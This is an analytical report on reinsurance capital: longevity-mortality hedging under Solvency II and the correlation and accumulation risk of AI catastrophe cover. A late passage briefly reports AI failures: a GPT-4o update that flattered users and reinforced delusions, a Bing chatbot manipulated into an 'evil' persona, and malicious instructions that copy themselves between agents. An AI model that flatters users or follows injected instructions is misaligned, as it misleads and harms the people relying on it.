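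The effect on the company's total capital requirement is smaller when it also holds other risks. Suppose it also needs 300 of capital for market risk, such as falls in share prices, and the rules set the correlation between market risk and life insurance risks at 0.25. Adding the longevity risk then raises the total requirement by 12, from 339 to 351.

The formula applies each imagined change in death rates only to policies that would lose money from it, and the PRA Rulebook requires companies to count any overall gain from such a scenario as zero. For example, a 20% fall in death rates might cost a company 100 on its annuities and earn it 80 on its life policies. The company would lose 20 overall, but its longevity requirement would be 100. It gets credit for the life policies only later, through the −0.25 correlation. The main exception is that a company may treat several policies on the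 same person as one.

The 15% and 20% also involve a good deal of judgment. In a 2004 survey by the consultancy Watson Wyatt, British firms assumed permanent falls in death rates of 5% to 35%, with an average of about 18% (EIOPA, 2014). Firms with their own capital models later reported a median of 25%. Across nine countries, death rates had fallen by more than 25% over fifteen years at almost all ages, but simulations of future improvements implied a smaller shock. EIOPA also warned that the 15% and 20% are based on a company whose customers are well spread across ages, social classes and places, and that a niche insurer could have a materially different exposure.

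### Why the correlation is not −1

For a single person with both a life policy and an annuity, the two risks could offset each other completely. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of supervisors that EIOPA replaced, accepted this but gave two reasons why it doesn't hold for whole portfolios. Life insurance customers may be young and annuity holders old, so a change in death rates can raise costs on one side without an equal gain on the other. Companies may also use separate mortality tables for the two groups, and if they update only one, they record a loss with no matching profit. CEIOPS thought these problems would matter less in a severe shock that affects people of all kinds, such as a medical advance. It settled on "a low negative value like -0.25" for the correlation between the two risks.

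Li and Haberman describe the same problem as basis risk, the risk that a hedge does not move in step with the liability it is meant to offset. They add that the two groups may come from different social classes and that insurers screen them differently. A life insurer often asks about a customer's health before selling a policy, while a company pension covers its workers whatever their health. A pension also pays a small amount every year from retirement until death, while a life policy pays one large amount at an unpredictable date. For an international reinsurer, the two groups may also live in different countries.

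A hedge can also fail for a legal reason. Li and Haberman point out that German life insurers must pass at least 90% of their annual profits to certain policyholders. If longer lives produce a profit on such policies, the company can't use most of it to cover losses on annuities, even if results on the two types of policy are perfectly negatively correlated.

### What British death rates imply

To measure the offset, Li and Haberman used the records of three groups of British men from 1983 to 2006: life insurance holders, members of insured company pension schemes, and annuity buyers. They imagined a company with 100,000 contracts. Some were pensions of $1,400 a year, or annuities of $1,300 a year, starting at 65. The rest were whole-life policies paying $100,000, sold at age 35. The two kinds of contract had about the same expected cost.

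They fitted three models of death rates to the records and used each to simulate 5,000 possible futures. They then tried every share of life policies from 0% to 100%, in steps of 1%, and recorded how much the best mix reduced the uncertainty in the company's total cost compared with a company that had only pensions or annuities.

The average reduction was about 60%, but that includes reductions in variance, which always look larger than reductions in the standard deviation. The 99th-percentile loss, the measure closest to the one regulators use, fell by 45% to 59%.

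These percentages still overstate the offset. The total number of contracts stayed at 100,000, so every life policy replaced a pension, and having fewer pensions reduces longevity risk whether or not life insurance hedges it. Under two of the models, the best mix for a company with pensions was about 45% life policies. Replacing 45% of the pensions with riskless contracts would have cut the standard deviation by 45%. The life policies cut it by 62%, so they must have offset much of the risk in the remaining pensions. Under the third model, the best mix was about 65% life policies, and the standard deviation fell by 49%, less than the 65% that riskless contracts would have achieved.

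The best mix and the risk that remains in it determine the correlation between the costs of the two products. This correlation is about −0.75 in the first two models and about −0.2 in the third. In the European formula, adding a second risk of 100 to a first risk of 100 would reduce the capital requirement by 29 at a correlation of −0.75, but increase it by 26 at −0.2.

The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about the distant future. In the first two, the ratio between the two groups' death rates settles in the long run, while the third allows the groups to keep drifting apart. The third fits the past data best on a standard statistical test, but Li and Haberman prefer the other two for a sixty-year projection because they expect different groups in one country to move together over that period. That expectation is plausible, since new treatments tend to reach everyone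 eventually, but 24 years of data can't establish it.

Li and Haberman also used historical simulation, which needs no model. They cut the records into blocks of five or ten years, drew blocks at random and joined them to make new histories. The reduction in the standard deviation for pensions was only 37% or 38%, closer to the third model's result than to the other two. For annuities, it was 62% to 76%, again closest to the third model, which gave 64% while the first two gave 53% and 54%. The third model therefore matches the historical simulation best in both cases, though it gives a smaller reduction than the other models for pensions and a larger one for annuities. The annuity results are less reliable because that group was much smaller and its death rates varied more.

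The offset is hard to see over short periods. Correlations between yearly changes in the death rates of life insurance customers and those of pensioners or annuity holders ranged from −0.11 to 0.13, depending on the age group. A perfect hedge would need a correlation of 1, since the same fall in death rates has to reach both groups. Li and Haberman cite a 2007 case study by Coughlan and colleagues, which found a stronger hedge over longer periods because random yearly noise matters less. A reinsurer that relies on the offset may have to wait decades for it and hold enough capital to survive until then.

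Li and Haberman's other tests show which mismatches matter most:

| Change to the example | Effect on the average reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Life insurance customers are 65 instead of 35 | About 17 points higher |
| Pensioners have the same death rates as life insurance customers | About 7 points higher |
| Life insurance payments follow deaths in the whole population | About 8 points lower |
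| Interest rate of 2% instead of 3% | Rises to above 70% |
| Interest rate of 4% instead of 3% | Falls to about 50% |
| 1,000 contracts instead of 100,000 | Falls below 40% |

The difference in age weakens the hedge most. The best hedge for a pension is therefore a life policy on someone who is also near retirement, but life insurance is most useful to younger people with children and mortgages. The last row reflects chance variation that a larger pool would average out, so reinsurers, which collect contracts from many insurers, have an advantage here.

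Li and Haberman used whole-life insurance to show the effect across all ages, although they note that term insurance is more popular in several countries. A ten-year term policy sold at 35 expires twenty years before its holder reaches 65. A reinsurer with mostly term business would have to keep replacing expired policies to maintain a hedge against pensions that last for decades, and it can't know how much new business it will be able to sell.

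### Do hedged insurers charge less?

If the natural hedge saves capital, insurers that sell both life insurance and annuities should be able to charge less for annuities. According to Li and Haberman, Cox and Lin found that annuity sellers with a more balanced mix of business tend to charge lower premiums, and that a balanced mix makes an insurer's yearly payments less volatile. This supports the idea that insurers pass on part of the saving, but it doesn't establish how much of the price difference comes from the hedge, since companies that sell both products may differ from specialists in other ways, such as size or expenses.

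The value of the hedge also depends on how scarce capital is. Gründl and colleagues (2006), also cited by Li and Haberman, modelled an insurer that maximizes shareholder value and found that natural hedging is optimal when equity is scarce, which agrees with Froot's result. A company with plenty of capital may do better by specializing in its most profitable product.

### Can pensioners in different countries offset each other?

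A reinsurer could also try to diversify longevity risk without life insurance, by covering pensioners in several countries. De Rosa and colleagues tested this for a British company with 1,000 annuities on men aged 65 to 75. They measured the company's risk by its risk margin, which is how much the cost of the annuities could exceed the expected cost in fifteen years' time, at the 99.5% level, as a share of the expected cost.

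The British company's margin stayed at 8.39% when it doubled in size by selling to more British men of the same ages, because all its customers face the same changes in medicine and habits. The margin fell to 7.87% when the company doubled by selling to Italian men instead. De Rosa and colleagues call the benefits of international expansion sizable.

But their own figures show almost no diversification benefit in this case. The Italian annuities alone had a margin of 7.39%, so adding them to a riskier British book would lower the average margin even if the two countries' death rates were perfectly correlated. In money terms, the margins for the separate British and Italian books add up to 2,275, the same as the margin for the combined book. The correlations between British and Italian death rates in the model are about 0.95 or higher, so combining the books can save little capital.

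The choice of age group made a bigger difference. The company could cut its margin to 6.61% by selling the 1,000 new annuities only to British men aged 66, whose death rates had the lowest estimated covariance with those of the other ages. Selling them only to Italian men aged 66 could cut it to 6.17%. Because the result depends so much on one year of birth, it may be partly due to chance in the estimates.

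Countries with less similar death rates would help more. When De Rosa and colleagues assumed that the foreign population's death rates were almost independent of Britain's, the margin fell by as much as 4 percentage points. It isn't clear where a reinsurer would find such a population. The country would need large private pensions and good records, and countries with both tend to share the same medical advances. If longevity risk can't be spread across countries, life insurance is one of the few things a reinsurer can hold to offset it.

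### What COVID-19 tested

A pandemic seems like an ideal test of a natural hedge because deaths rise among insured workers and pensioners in the same year. A reinsurer that covers both groups should lose money on the workers and gain on the pensioners. CEIOPS expected the offset to work better in a shock that hits everyone. During COVID-19, life insurers paid billions of dollars in extra claims, and pension providers stopped paying many pensioners earlier than they had planned.

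However, the gains and losses differ in size and timing. Suppose a reinsurer insures the lives of a million workers for $100,000 each and covers pensions of $10,000 a year for 100,000 pensioners. A pandemic kills an extra one in 1,000 of the workers and an extra one in 100 of the pensioners, which is 1,000 people in each group. The reinsurer owes $100 million in life insurance claims at once. In the first year it saves about $10 million on pensions. If the pensioners who died would otherwise have lived another eight years, it eventually saves about $80 million before interest. If they were frail and would have lived only three more years, it saves about $30 million.

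The reinsurer can record the whole saving immediately by reducing the reserves it holds for those pensioners. But it needs cash to pay the death claims, and a lower reserve for pensions due in 2028 provides little cash in the year of the pandemic.

COVID-19 was also much more dangerous for old people than for the young. This helped the hedge by increasing deaths among pensioners relative to deaths among workers, but the oldest pensioners had the fewest payments left, so their deaths saved insurers less. Each company's outcome also depended on where its customers lived, because waves of infection reached countries at different times and with different severity. A reinsurer with life insurance in one country and pensions in another could have large losses on the first and modest gains on the second.

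The European rules give no credit for this kind of offset. They treat a pandemic as life catastrophe risk, separate from the permanent 15% rise in death rates, and set its correlation with longevity risk at zero. If a reinsurer needs 100 of capital for life catastrophes and adds longevity risk that would need 100 alone, its total rises by 41 instead of 22. This seems reasonable, because a natural hedge protects against a lasting change in how long people live but does much less in a single terrible year, when a reinsurer is most likely to run out of money.

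### Savings that come only from the rules

An insurer may pass longevity risk to a reinsurer because the reinsurer has life insurance that offsets the risk, or because it operates under rules that require less capital. Both kinds of deal reduce the capital the two companies are required to hold, but only the first reduces the capital they need to cover their risks.

Suppose an annuity company must hold 100 units of capital for its longevity risk. If it passes the risk to a life reinsurer that already must hold 100 for mortality risk under the same rules, the reinsurer has to add only 22 because the two risks partly offset each other. Together, the two companies save 78. If the annuity company instead chooses a reinsurer with no life insurance, in a country that requires only 40 for the same promise, the two companies save 60. But nothing offsets the longevity risk in this case, and less capital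 backs the pensions. Calculating both companies' capital under one set of rules distinguishes the two cases, because only the saving of 78 remains.

A rule change can alter demand for longevity swaps in the same way. European insurers must hold a risk margin on top of their expected claims. The margin is meant to cover the cost of holding capital until the last policy ends, so it is especially large for annuities. De Rosa and colleagues use a simplified version of it. The European Commission's 2025 amendments reduce the margin through a factor that depends on how far in the future the capital will be needed. The Commission expects this to free money for investment. The smaller margin also makes longevity risk cheaper for an insurer to keep, which should reduce what the insurer is willing to pay a reinsurer to take it, even though life expectancy has not changed.

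Some of the saving of 78 may also come from the rules, because the formula uses a correlation of −0.25 for every company. One company's life policies might cover 60-year-olds in the same towns as its pensioners, while another's cover 30-year-olds on another continent. If the first company's true correlation is −0.75, it needs to hold only 71, which is 51 less than the formula requires. If the second company's is zero, it should hold 141, which is 19 more than the formula requires. Solvency II lets a company replace the standard formula with its own model if its supervisor approves, and large reinsurers commonly do, but they then have to justify their own correlation. CEIOPS recommended in 2010 that supervisors start collecting insurers' data, including changes in the death rates they assume, so that later versions of the formula could use measured correlations.

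## Would cover for AI catastrophes offset a reinsurer's existing risks?

A reinsurer needs less capital to hold life insurance and annuities together, because a change in death rates that causes losses on one produces gains on the other. Cover for AI catastrophes would reduce capital needs in the same way only if an AI disaster made some other part of the reinsurer's business more profitable. Most parts would lose money or barely change. Annuities are the main exception, because a disaster that kills many pensioners reduces future payments, but these savings would be small and arrive slowly. Some reinsurers could still charge less for AI cover because its losses are unrelated to those on most of what they hold.

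### What a large reinsurer holds

Swiss Re's *Annual Report 2025* lists the company's main risks at the start of 2026, each measured by the average unexpected loss in the worst 1% of years.

| Risk | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Property and casualty insurance | 13.0 |
| Life and health insurance | 9.1 |
| Financial markets | 9.8 |
| Credit | 3.5 |
| Diversification benefit | −15.7 |
| Total | 19.8 |

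Holding the four categories together reduces the total by 44%. Under the square-root formula in the European rules, four unrelated risks of these sizes would come to $19.0 billion, so Swiss Re's total implies an average correlation of only about 0.03. This estimate is rough because Swiss Re uses a much more detailed model. But most of the $15.7 billion reduction clearly depends on the four categories rarely having very large losses in the same year, and an AI disaster could cause such losses in several of them at once.

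If a reinsurer of this size sells AI cover that would need $1 billion of capital on its own, the same formula gives the extra capital the reinsurer needs. The last column is based on investors wanting a return of 5% a year on that extra capital.

| Correlation with the existing book | Extra capital | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $519 million | $26 million |
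| 0.25 | $273 million | $14 million |
| 0 | $25 million | $1.3 million |
| −0.25 | −$226 million | −$11 million |

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has measured how losses from one would correlate with a reinsurer's other losses. The best available substitute is to consider how a catastrophe would affect each of the reinsurer's existing lines of business.

### Which lines would lose, and which would gain

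The table covers a failure of a widely used AI model and an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help. "Published" means insurers or researchers have described the exposure. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the contracts work.

| Line | Model failure | Epidemic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Large loss | Little effect | Published for model failure, otherwise inferred |
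| Liability | Loss | Loss if courts hold an insured company responsible | Published for model failure, otherwise inferred |
| Property | Little effect without physical damage | Little effect | Inferred |
| Credit insurance | Loss if AI companies default | Loss if businesses fail | Exposure published, effect inferred |
| Life insurance | Little effect | Large loss | Inferred from pandemics |
| Annuities | Little effect | Gain, mostly in later years | Inferred |
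| Investments | Loss | Loss | Published for AI failures, otherwise inferred |

The overlap is clearest in cyber and liability insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents already comes from cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, which seldom mention AI. If a reinsurer backs those policies and also sells separate AI cover, one faulty model could cause claims on both. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also lists fraud, copyright disputes and business interruption without physical damage as exposures.

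Property insurance is different because an AI failure can't cause a hurricane or an earthquake. Swiss Re's largest single exposure is to an Atlantic hurricane, where a one-in-200 loss would be $7.6 billion, followed by a Californian earthquake at $4.9 billion. AI cover should be almost unrelated to either. An AI failure could still cause property losses in some cases, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or chemical plant that starts fires. Data centres also put a lot of insured property in one place, but a fire at one is usually an ordinary property loss.

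Credit insurance, which pays lenders when borrowers default, has recently become a way for insurers to take on AI risk. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, banks that insure their data-centre loans typically pass 20% to 50% of the risk to insurers. More than 70 insurers now sell credit insurance for project finance, up from a handful a decade ago. If a disaster made customers or governments stop using a company's models, the data centres built for that company could lose their income.

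An AI catastrophe might slightly reduce claims in a few lines of insurance. For example, an epidemic that kept people at home would reduce car accidents. These savings would probably be too small to offset much of a large AI claim.

### A disaster that kills many people

Annuities offer the best case for a real offset. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic kills 10,000 workers, each insured for $100,000, and 10,000 pensioners, each receiving $10,000 a year. The reinsurer owes $1 billion in death claims within months. Its savings on pensions depend on how old the pensioners were. The table uses the same death rates as the earlier longevity swap, ignores interest and assumes the pensioners who died were in average health.

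| Age of the pensioners who die | Saved in the first year | Saved in the first ten years | Saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | $99 million | $920 million | $1,870 million |
| 75 | $98 million | $800 million | $1,170 million |
| 85 | $96 million | $580 million | $650 million |

The total offset ranges from 65% to 187% of the death claims, but the first year's savings cover only about a tenth of the claims, as in the earlier pandemic example. Later savings are worth less today, so at a 3% interest rate the $1,870 million is worth about $1,370 million.

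The split between workers and pensioners matters even more. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, but a designed or modified pathogen might not. If an epidemic killed 20,000 of these workers and only 1,000 pensioners aged 75, the reinsurer would owe $2 billion and eventually save $117 million.

The offset is also small compared with the annuities needed to produce it. If an epidemic kills an extra 1% of a group of 75-year-old pensioners, the cost of the group's pensions falls by about 1%. A reinsurer would therefore need about $100 billion of annuities to offset a $1 billion claim on AI cover. A permanent 20% fall in death rates would raise the cost of those annuities by about $12 billion. Taking on annuities to hedge AI cover would make no sense, though a reinsurer that already holds them could reasonably count the offset.

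Swiss Re would lose money overall in a deadly epidemic. It estimates that a one-in-200 lethal pandemic would cost it $3.6 billion. Its *Financial Condition Report 2025* lists mortality trends and lethal pandemics as the main drivers of its life and health risk. Selling AI cover that pays after a deadly epidemic would add to the large exposure such a company already has.

### If AI lengthens lives instead

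AI could also cost annuity providers money without any disaster, by speeding up medical research. Several actuaries and consultants have published scenarios for this.

WTW (2025), a consultancy that advises pension plans, estimated that healthier lifestyles could add a year to British life expectancy over the next decade. Better cancer treatment and better diabetes management could add six months each, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease could add three months. WTW concluded that gains of around two years were feasible and would raise a typical pension plan's liabilities by about 10%.

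It also considered a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could bring a century of medical progress in a decade. In a British mortality model, remaining life expectancy at 65 rises from about 23 years to about 30 over the next century. If that rise happened in ten years, liabilities would increase by about 25%. WTW thinks a smaller improvement is more likely, and calls its estimates crude.

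These numbers are large by the standards of insurance regulation. WTW's two-year scenario would cost about as much as the 20% fall in death rates in the European rules, and its seven-year scenario nearly three times as much. WTW's changes take a decade, while the fall in the rules is immediate. Insurers would therefore have some time to raise prices on new annuities, but they couldn't raise them on annuities already sold.

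Other forecasts are slower or less specific. In *AI as a Principal Driver of Mortality Improvement*, Woo (2025) suggests that US life expectancy might rise by five years between 2030 and 2055, compared with 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. In *AI-Driven Disruption*, Shang (2025) considers gains of five, ten and twenty years. Pension plans could manage five extra years over two or three decades, but ten would make their liabilities grow rapidly, and twenty would make many plans unsustainable without drastic reform.

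*Breaking the Mortality Curve* (2025) forecasts that investment in longevity research could make mortality improvements 18% to 31% larger than traditional projections by 2040. Its high-investment scenario assumes at least $15 billion of funding a year, but venture capital funding for longevity startups was about $4.1 billion in 2024. Funding is also a weak predictor of whether treatments will work.

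Treatments already in use have smaller effects. Ochalek and her co-authors at the reinsurer RGA report in *Pension Plan Sponsors May Be Facing a Turning Point* (2026) that weight-loss drugs could reduce population mortality by 3.5% over 20 years, or 8.5% in an optimistic case. If death rates fell by 1.5% a year in the long term instead of 1.0%, a $500 million pension plan would owe about $6.5 million more. RGA earns money by taking on pension risk, so it has no obvious reason to understate these effects.

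In *Implications of AI Advancement on Human Lifespan* (2025), Tan, a valuation actuary at Swiss Re writing in a personal capacity, found no clearly observable effect of AI on longevity yet. Tan recommends testing longevity gains of five, ten and fifteen years. Tan warns that an insurer that overestimates the gains from AI medicine will hold too little money for life insurance claims, while one that underestimates them will hold too little for annuities.

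### When one technology can move death rates either way

If AI might cause a deadly disaster or lengthen lives, large rises and large falls in death rates both become more likely, even if the average forecast stays the same. Suppose that, without AI, changes in death rates follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a one-in-200 chance of a fall of more than 20%. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI lowers death rates by a further 30%, and a 1% chance that it raises them by 30%. The standard deviation grows by only 14%, but the chance of a fall of more than 20% nearly triples, to about one in 72, and so does the chance of a rise that large.

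In this case, a company with only annuities or only life insurance would need much more capital, while one with a perfect natural hedge would still need none. Greater uncertainty about AI therefore makes a good natural hedge more valuable. Swiss Re already places mortality trends and longevity under a single risk limit, which makes sense if the two offset each other.

The hedge should work best if AI changes death rates gradually, at all ages and in all social groups, as better cancer treatment might. Bhattacharya-Craven and Nabholz, writing for the Geneva Association in 2026, expect medical innovation to mostly benefit insurers that cover deaths, while longer lives may affect annuities. Shang expects longer lives to strain life insurance reserves too, but that seems wrong for ordinary death cover, because a later death means a later claim or none.

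An Alzheimer's drug would be much harder to hedge. It would help mostly old people, so the reinsurer would pay pensions for longer while life insurance claims for working-age customers barely changed. Death rates in England and Wales have already diverged by age. Insurance Business' *Latest CMI mortality model signals further rise in UK life expectancy* reports that death rates at older ages reached record lows in 2025, but those of men aged 45 to 64 remained above their 2015–2019 average. A reinsurer that had expected both to return to their old trend could lose money on annuities and life insurance at the same time.

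Income could also separate the groups. Ochalek and colleagues note that life expectancy tends to rise faster for people with larger pensions. If wealthy pensioners get AI-assisted treatments years before most insured workers do, the annuities become more expensive first.

Rapid progress in AI could also cause losses on both annuities and AI catastrophe cover. More capable models might discover drugs that help people live longer, which would increase annuity payments, and might also make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen. A reinsurer that sells both kinds of cover could face both losses within the same decade, even if not in the same year. This link is an inference, and its strength would depend on how well safeguards kept pace with the models' capabilities.

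### Investment losses when claims arrive

Reinsurers invest their premiums and capital until they need the money for claims. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause a sudden loss of confidence, with falling share prices and tighter credit. Even an insurer with no direct AI exposure would lose money on its investments. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it led to a wider slowdown.

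The share falls of autumn 2026 give an idea of how far AI-linked prices can move, although no such disaster caused them. In the week ending November 20, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 8.6% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 10%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). Seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks. Analysts in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) blamed doubts about the cost and profitability of AI, the results of the American midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive.

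Falling share prices are a smaller risk to a large reinsurer than rising credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments. Swiss Re's solvency ratio, which compares the capital it has with the capital it must hold, was 250% at the start of 2026. A 25% fall in share prices would lower the ratio by 2 percentage points, or about $0.3 billion if the required capital stayed the same. A rise of half a percentage point in credit spreads would lower it by 7 points, or about $1.2 billion.

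Credit spreads matter because companies increasingly borrow to build data centres. The European Central Bank has warned that this borrowing could spread losses from share markets to bond markets (The Brussels Times, *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*, 2026). Spreads on ten-year bonds from the largest cloud companies widened by about 0.5 points in 2026, compared with 0.2 points for high-quality industrial companies unrelated to AI. Swiss Re's 7-point figure assumes a general rise in spreads, so a rise limited to AI companies would cost Swiss Re less.

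Gains on government bonds can offset some of the losses. On November 20, as AI shares fell, investors bought US Treasury bonds, and the yield on ten-year bonds dropped to 4.95%, according to Exame's *Tombo das ações de IA derruba Nasdaq em 5,28%* (2026). But lower interest rates increase the present value of claims due decades from now. Swiss Re calculates that a fall of half a percentage point in interest rates would reduce its solvency ratio by 5 percentage points, even after counting the gain on its bonds.

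If all three changes happened together and their effects simply added up, Swiss Re's ratio would fall by 14 points, equivalent to about $2.4 billion, which is more than twice a $1 billion AI claim. The ratio would still be about 236%, so the company's survival wouldn't be in doubt. But its investment losses would be largest just when it had to pay the claim, and Froot's pricing rule would require a higher return for that reason.

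A reinsurer has more control over its investments than over the weather or death rates, so one that sells AI cover could hold fewer AI-linked assets. Between October 6 and late November 2026, technology shares fell far below their high, while health care shares rose about 6% and shares in makers of everyday consumer goods rose almost 12%, according to AskTraders' *Northwestern Mutual's Schutte Warns AI Funding Strain Could Hit US Economy*. The Business Times' *Axa warns on data centre ‘gambles’ as private credit risks rise* reports that the French insurer AXA already avoids data centres built for a single customer or technology.

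Finding all the AI-linked assets is difficult, however. CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure* reports that PGIM, the investment arm of Prudential Insurance, now screens every bond and loan in a portfolio of nearly $1 trillion for indirect exposure, such as a borrower's dependence on spending by AI companies. And a disaster severe enough to cause a recession would reduce the value of most shares and company bonds, including those unrelated to AI.

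### Which reinsurers could charge less

The case for a discount is strongest for a reinsurer that mainly covers hurricanes and earthquakes, has little cyber or liability business and invests mostly in short-term government bonds. The correlation between its existing risks and AI cover could be close to zero, which would reduce the yearly capital cost in the earlier example from $50 million to about $1.3 million. The reinsurer would have to be confident in that estimate, because the cost would be about $14 million if the true correlation were 0.25.

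A reinsurer with a large cyber and liability business should expect a much higher correlation and a much smaller discount. A broad company like Swiss Re would fall in between, since it has cyber, liability, life insurance and credit risks as well as large natural catastrophe risks. The correlation might be negative only for a reinsurer with far more annuities than life insurance, and only on cover for disasters that kill many pensioners, so it would not justify a discount on cover for a model failure.

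Even the best-placed reinsurer could offer the full discount only on a small amount of AI cover. Suppose it sold ten contracts that would each need $1 billion of capital on their own and would all be triggered by the same disaster. If AI losses are unrelated to the rest of its book, the first contract requires about $25 million of extra capital, but the tenth requires about $433 million because the reinsurer already holds nine contracts that would lose money in the same disaster.

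## How many policyholders could one AI failure hit at once?

If an insurer sells small AI policies to thousands of businesses that depend on the same few models, one failure could produce claims on many of those policies at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. A reinsurer has the same problem when it holds ten contracts covering the same disaster. Three companies supply most of the models that other businesses build on, so one failure could plausibly reach thousands of policyholders. No AI failure has yet caused insured losses on that scale.

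### What a small correlation does to a large pool

In the earlier example, a pool of 10,000 independent policies needed about $270 of capital per policy, while a pool whose policies all lose money together needed $99,000 per policy. Most AI risks probably fall between these two cases, and a short formula describes that range.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, n the number of policies, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. Each policy adds σ² to the variance of the total loss, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs adds 2ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

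σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, but ρ stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss for the earlier policies, which each had a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim.

| Policies | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,950 | $9,950 |
| 100 | $995 | $2,427 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $2,227 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $2,225 |

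With 10,000 policies, a correlation of 0.05 between losses makes the standard deviation of the average loss per policy about 22 times as large as it would be if losses were independent. Selling another 990,000 policies reduces that standard deviation by about $2. At this correlation, no pool, however large, is better diversified than 20 independent policies.

Very different patterns of loss can produce the same correlation between claims, even one as low as 0.05. Suppose claims are independent in ordinary years, and in a bad year a shared failure raises every policyholder's chance of a claim. Each row below describes 10,000 policies with an average of 100 claims a year and a correlation of exactly 0.05.

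| Chance of a bad year | Claims in an ordinary year | Claims in a bad year | Claims at the one-in-200 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26 | 767 | about 810 |
| 1 in 100 | 78 | 2,314 | about 2,310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 7,132 | about 120 |

The bottom row shows the most dangerous case. Policyholders' losses look independent for centuries, so past claims don't reveal the risk, and then 71% of policyholders claim in the same year. The one-in-200 standard also misses the risk, because the bad year is rarer than that. The standard would require slightly less capital here than for a pool of truly independent policies, which had 127 claims at the one-in-200 point. This is why insurers worry most about correlation that rises in extreme events.

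Trout and colleagues warn that diversification can fail completely if AI losses are extreme enough. Once a single event can outweigh the rest of an insurer's portfolio, each new policy adds more exposure to that event than its premium can cover.

Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. His comparison depends on the size of the claims. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million, but at $5 million each they would total $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover above that level.

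### How many businesses share a model

Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They cite a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as a share of the market for business access to models through an API, which lets a company's software send requests to a model. That market is only part of all AI use, and it excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

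The figure also doesn't mean that one failure would hit a third of all users, because each provider offers several families of models, which can fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so an outage at one of them could take two competing models offline together.

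An insurer needs to know which of its own policyholders an AI failure would affect. *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes a cyber catastrophe model with three parts: how often an event happens, which companies it reaches (its footprint), and how much each one loses. Cyber insurers can estimate footprints partly by scanning companies' systems from the outside, but this works less well for AI. A scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, as Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum note in *AI Catastrophe Risk* (2026), but it can't easily show what for. A company that uses Claude to summarize meetings would hardly notice a faulty update, while one that uses it to approve payments could lose millions.

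### How policyholders can fail together

A provider can introduce a defect with an ordinary update. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. The update could have changed the behaviour of a customer-service agent built on the model, even if the business using the agent had altered nothing. Leung and colleagues point out that a faulty model update, unlike a hurricane, doesn't come from outside the insured businesses and has no measurable strength. An insurer therefore has no equivalent of a wind map to show which customers were affected and how badly.

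A model can also become unavailable. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after its general release, and the model didn't return until July 1. Laux and colleagues call this the first time the government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in three days. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year could stop work at thousands of them, and the shutdown might not count as a technical failure under their insurance policies.

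Attackers can exploit one flaw in many places. Security researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, that could have leaked sensitive customer data from all of its agents. Other flaws could affect several providers at once, because many agents connect to other software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. According to Trout and colleagues, attacks that could disrupt AI agents everywhere have so far appeared only in demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

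AI can also help attackers harm companies that don't use AI. In January and February 2026, an unsophisticated criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries. Laux and colleagues report that the attacker needed only weak passwords and a fast way to find them, not a new software flaw. An insurer that tracked only its customers' use of AI would miss this exposure.

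AI agents that interact might cause losses even if each one works as its developer intended. Trout and colleagues compare this to trading programs that react to one another and crash a market in minutes. They also give an example from 2023 in which nobody lost much money. People persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study full-time how groups of agents fail, so insurers have little research to help them estimate how many policyholders such a failure would hit.

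A court ruling can create losses for many policyholders without any new AI failure. In February 2025, a US court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. Laux and colleagues describe it as the first US decision to reject a fair-use defence for AI training. If higher courts adopted the same reasoning broadly, many developers could become liable at once for work they did years earlier, and the claims could fall on several years of policies. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

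### Is AI already a single point of failure?

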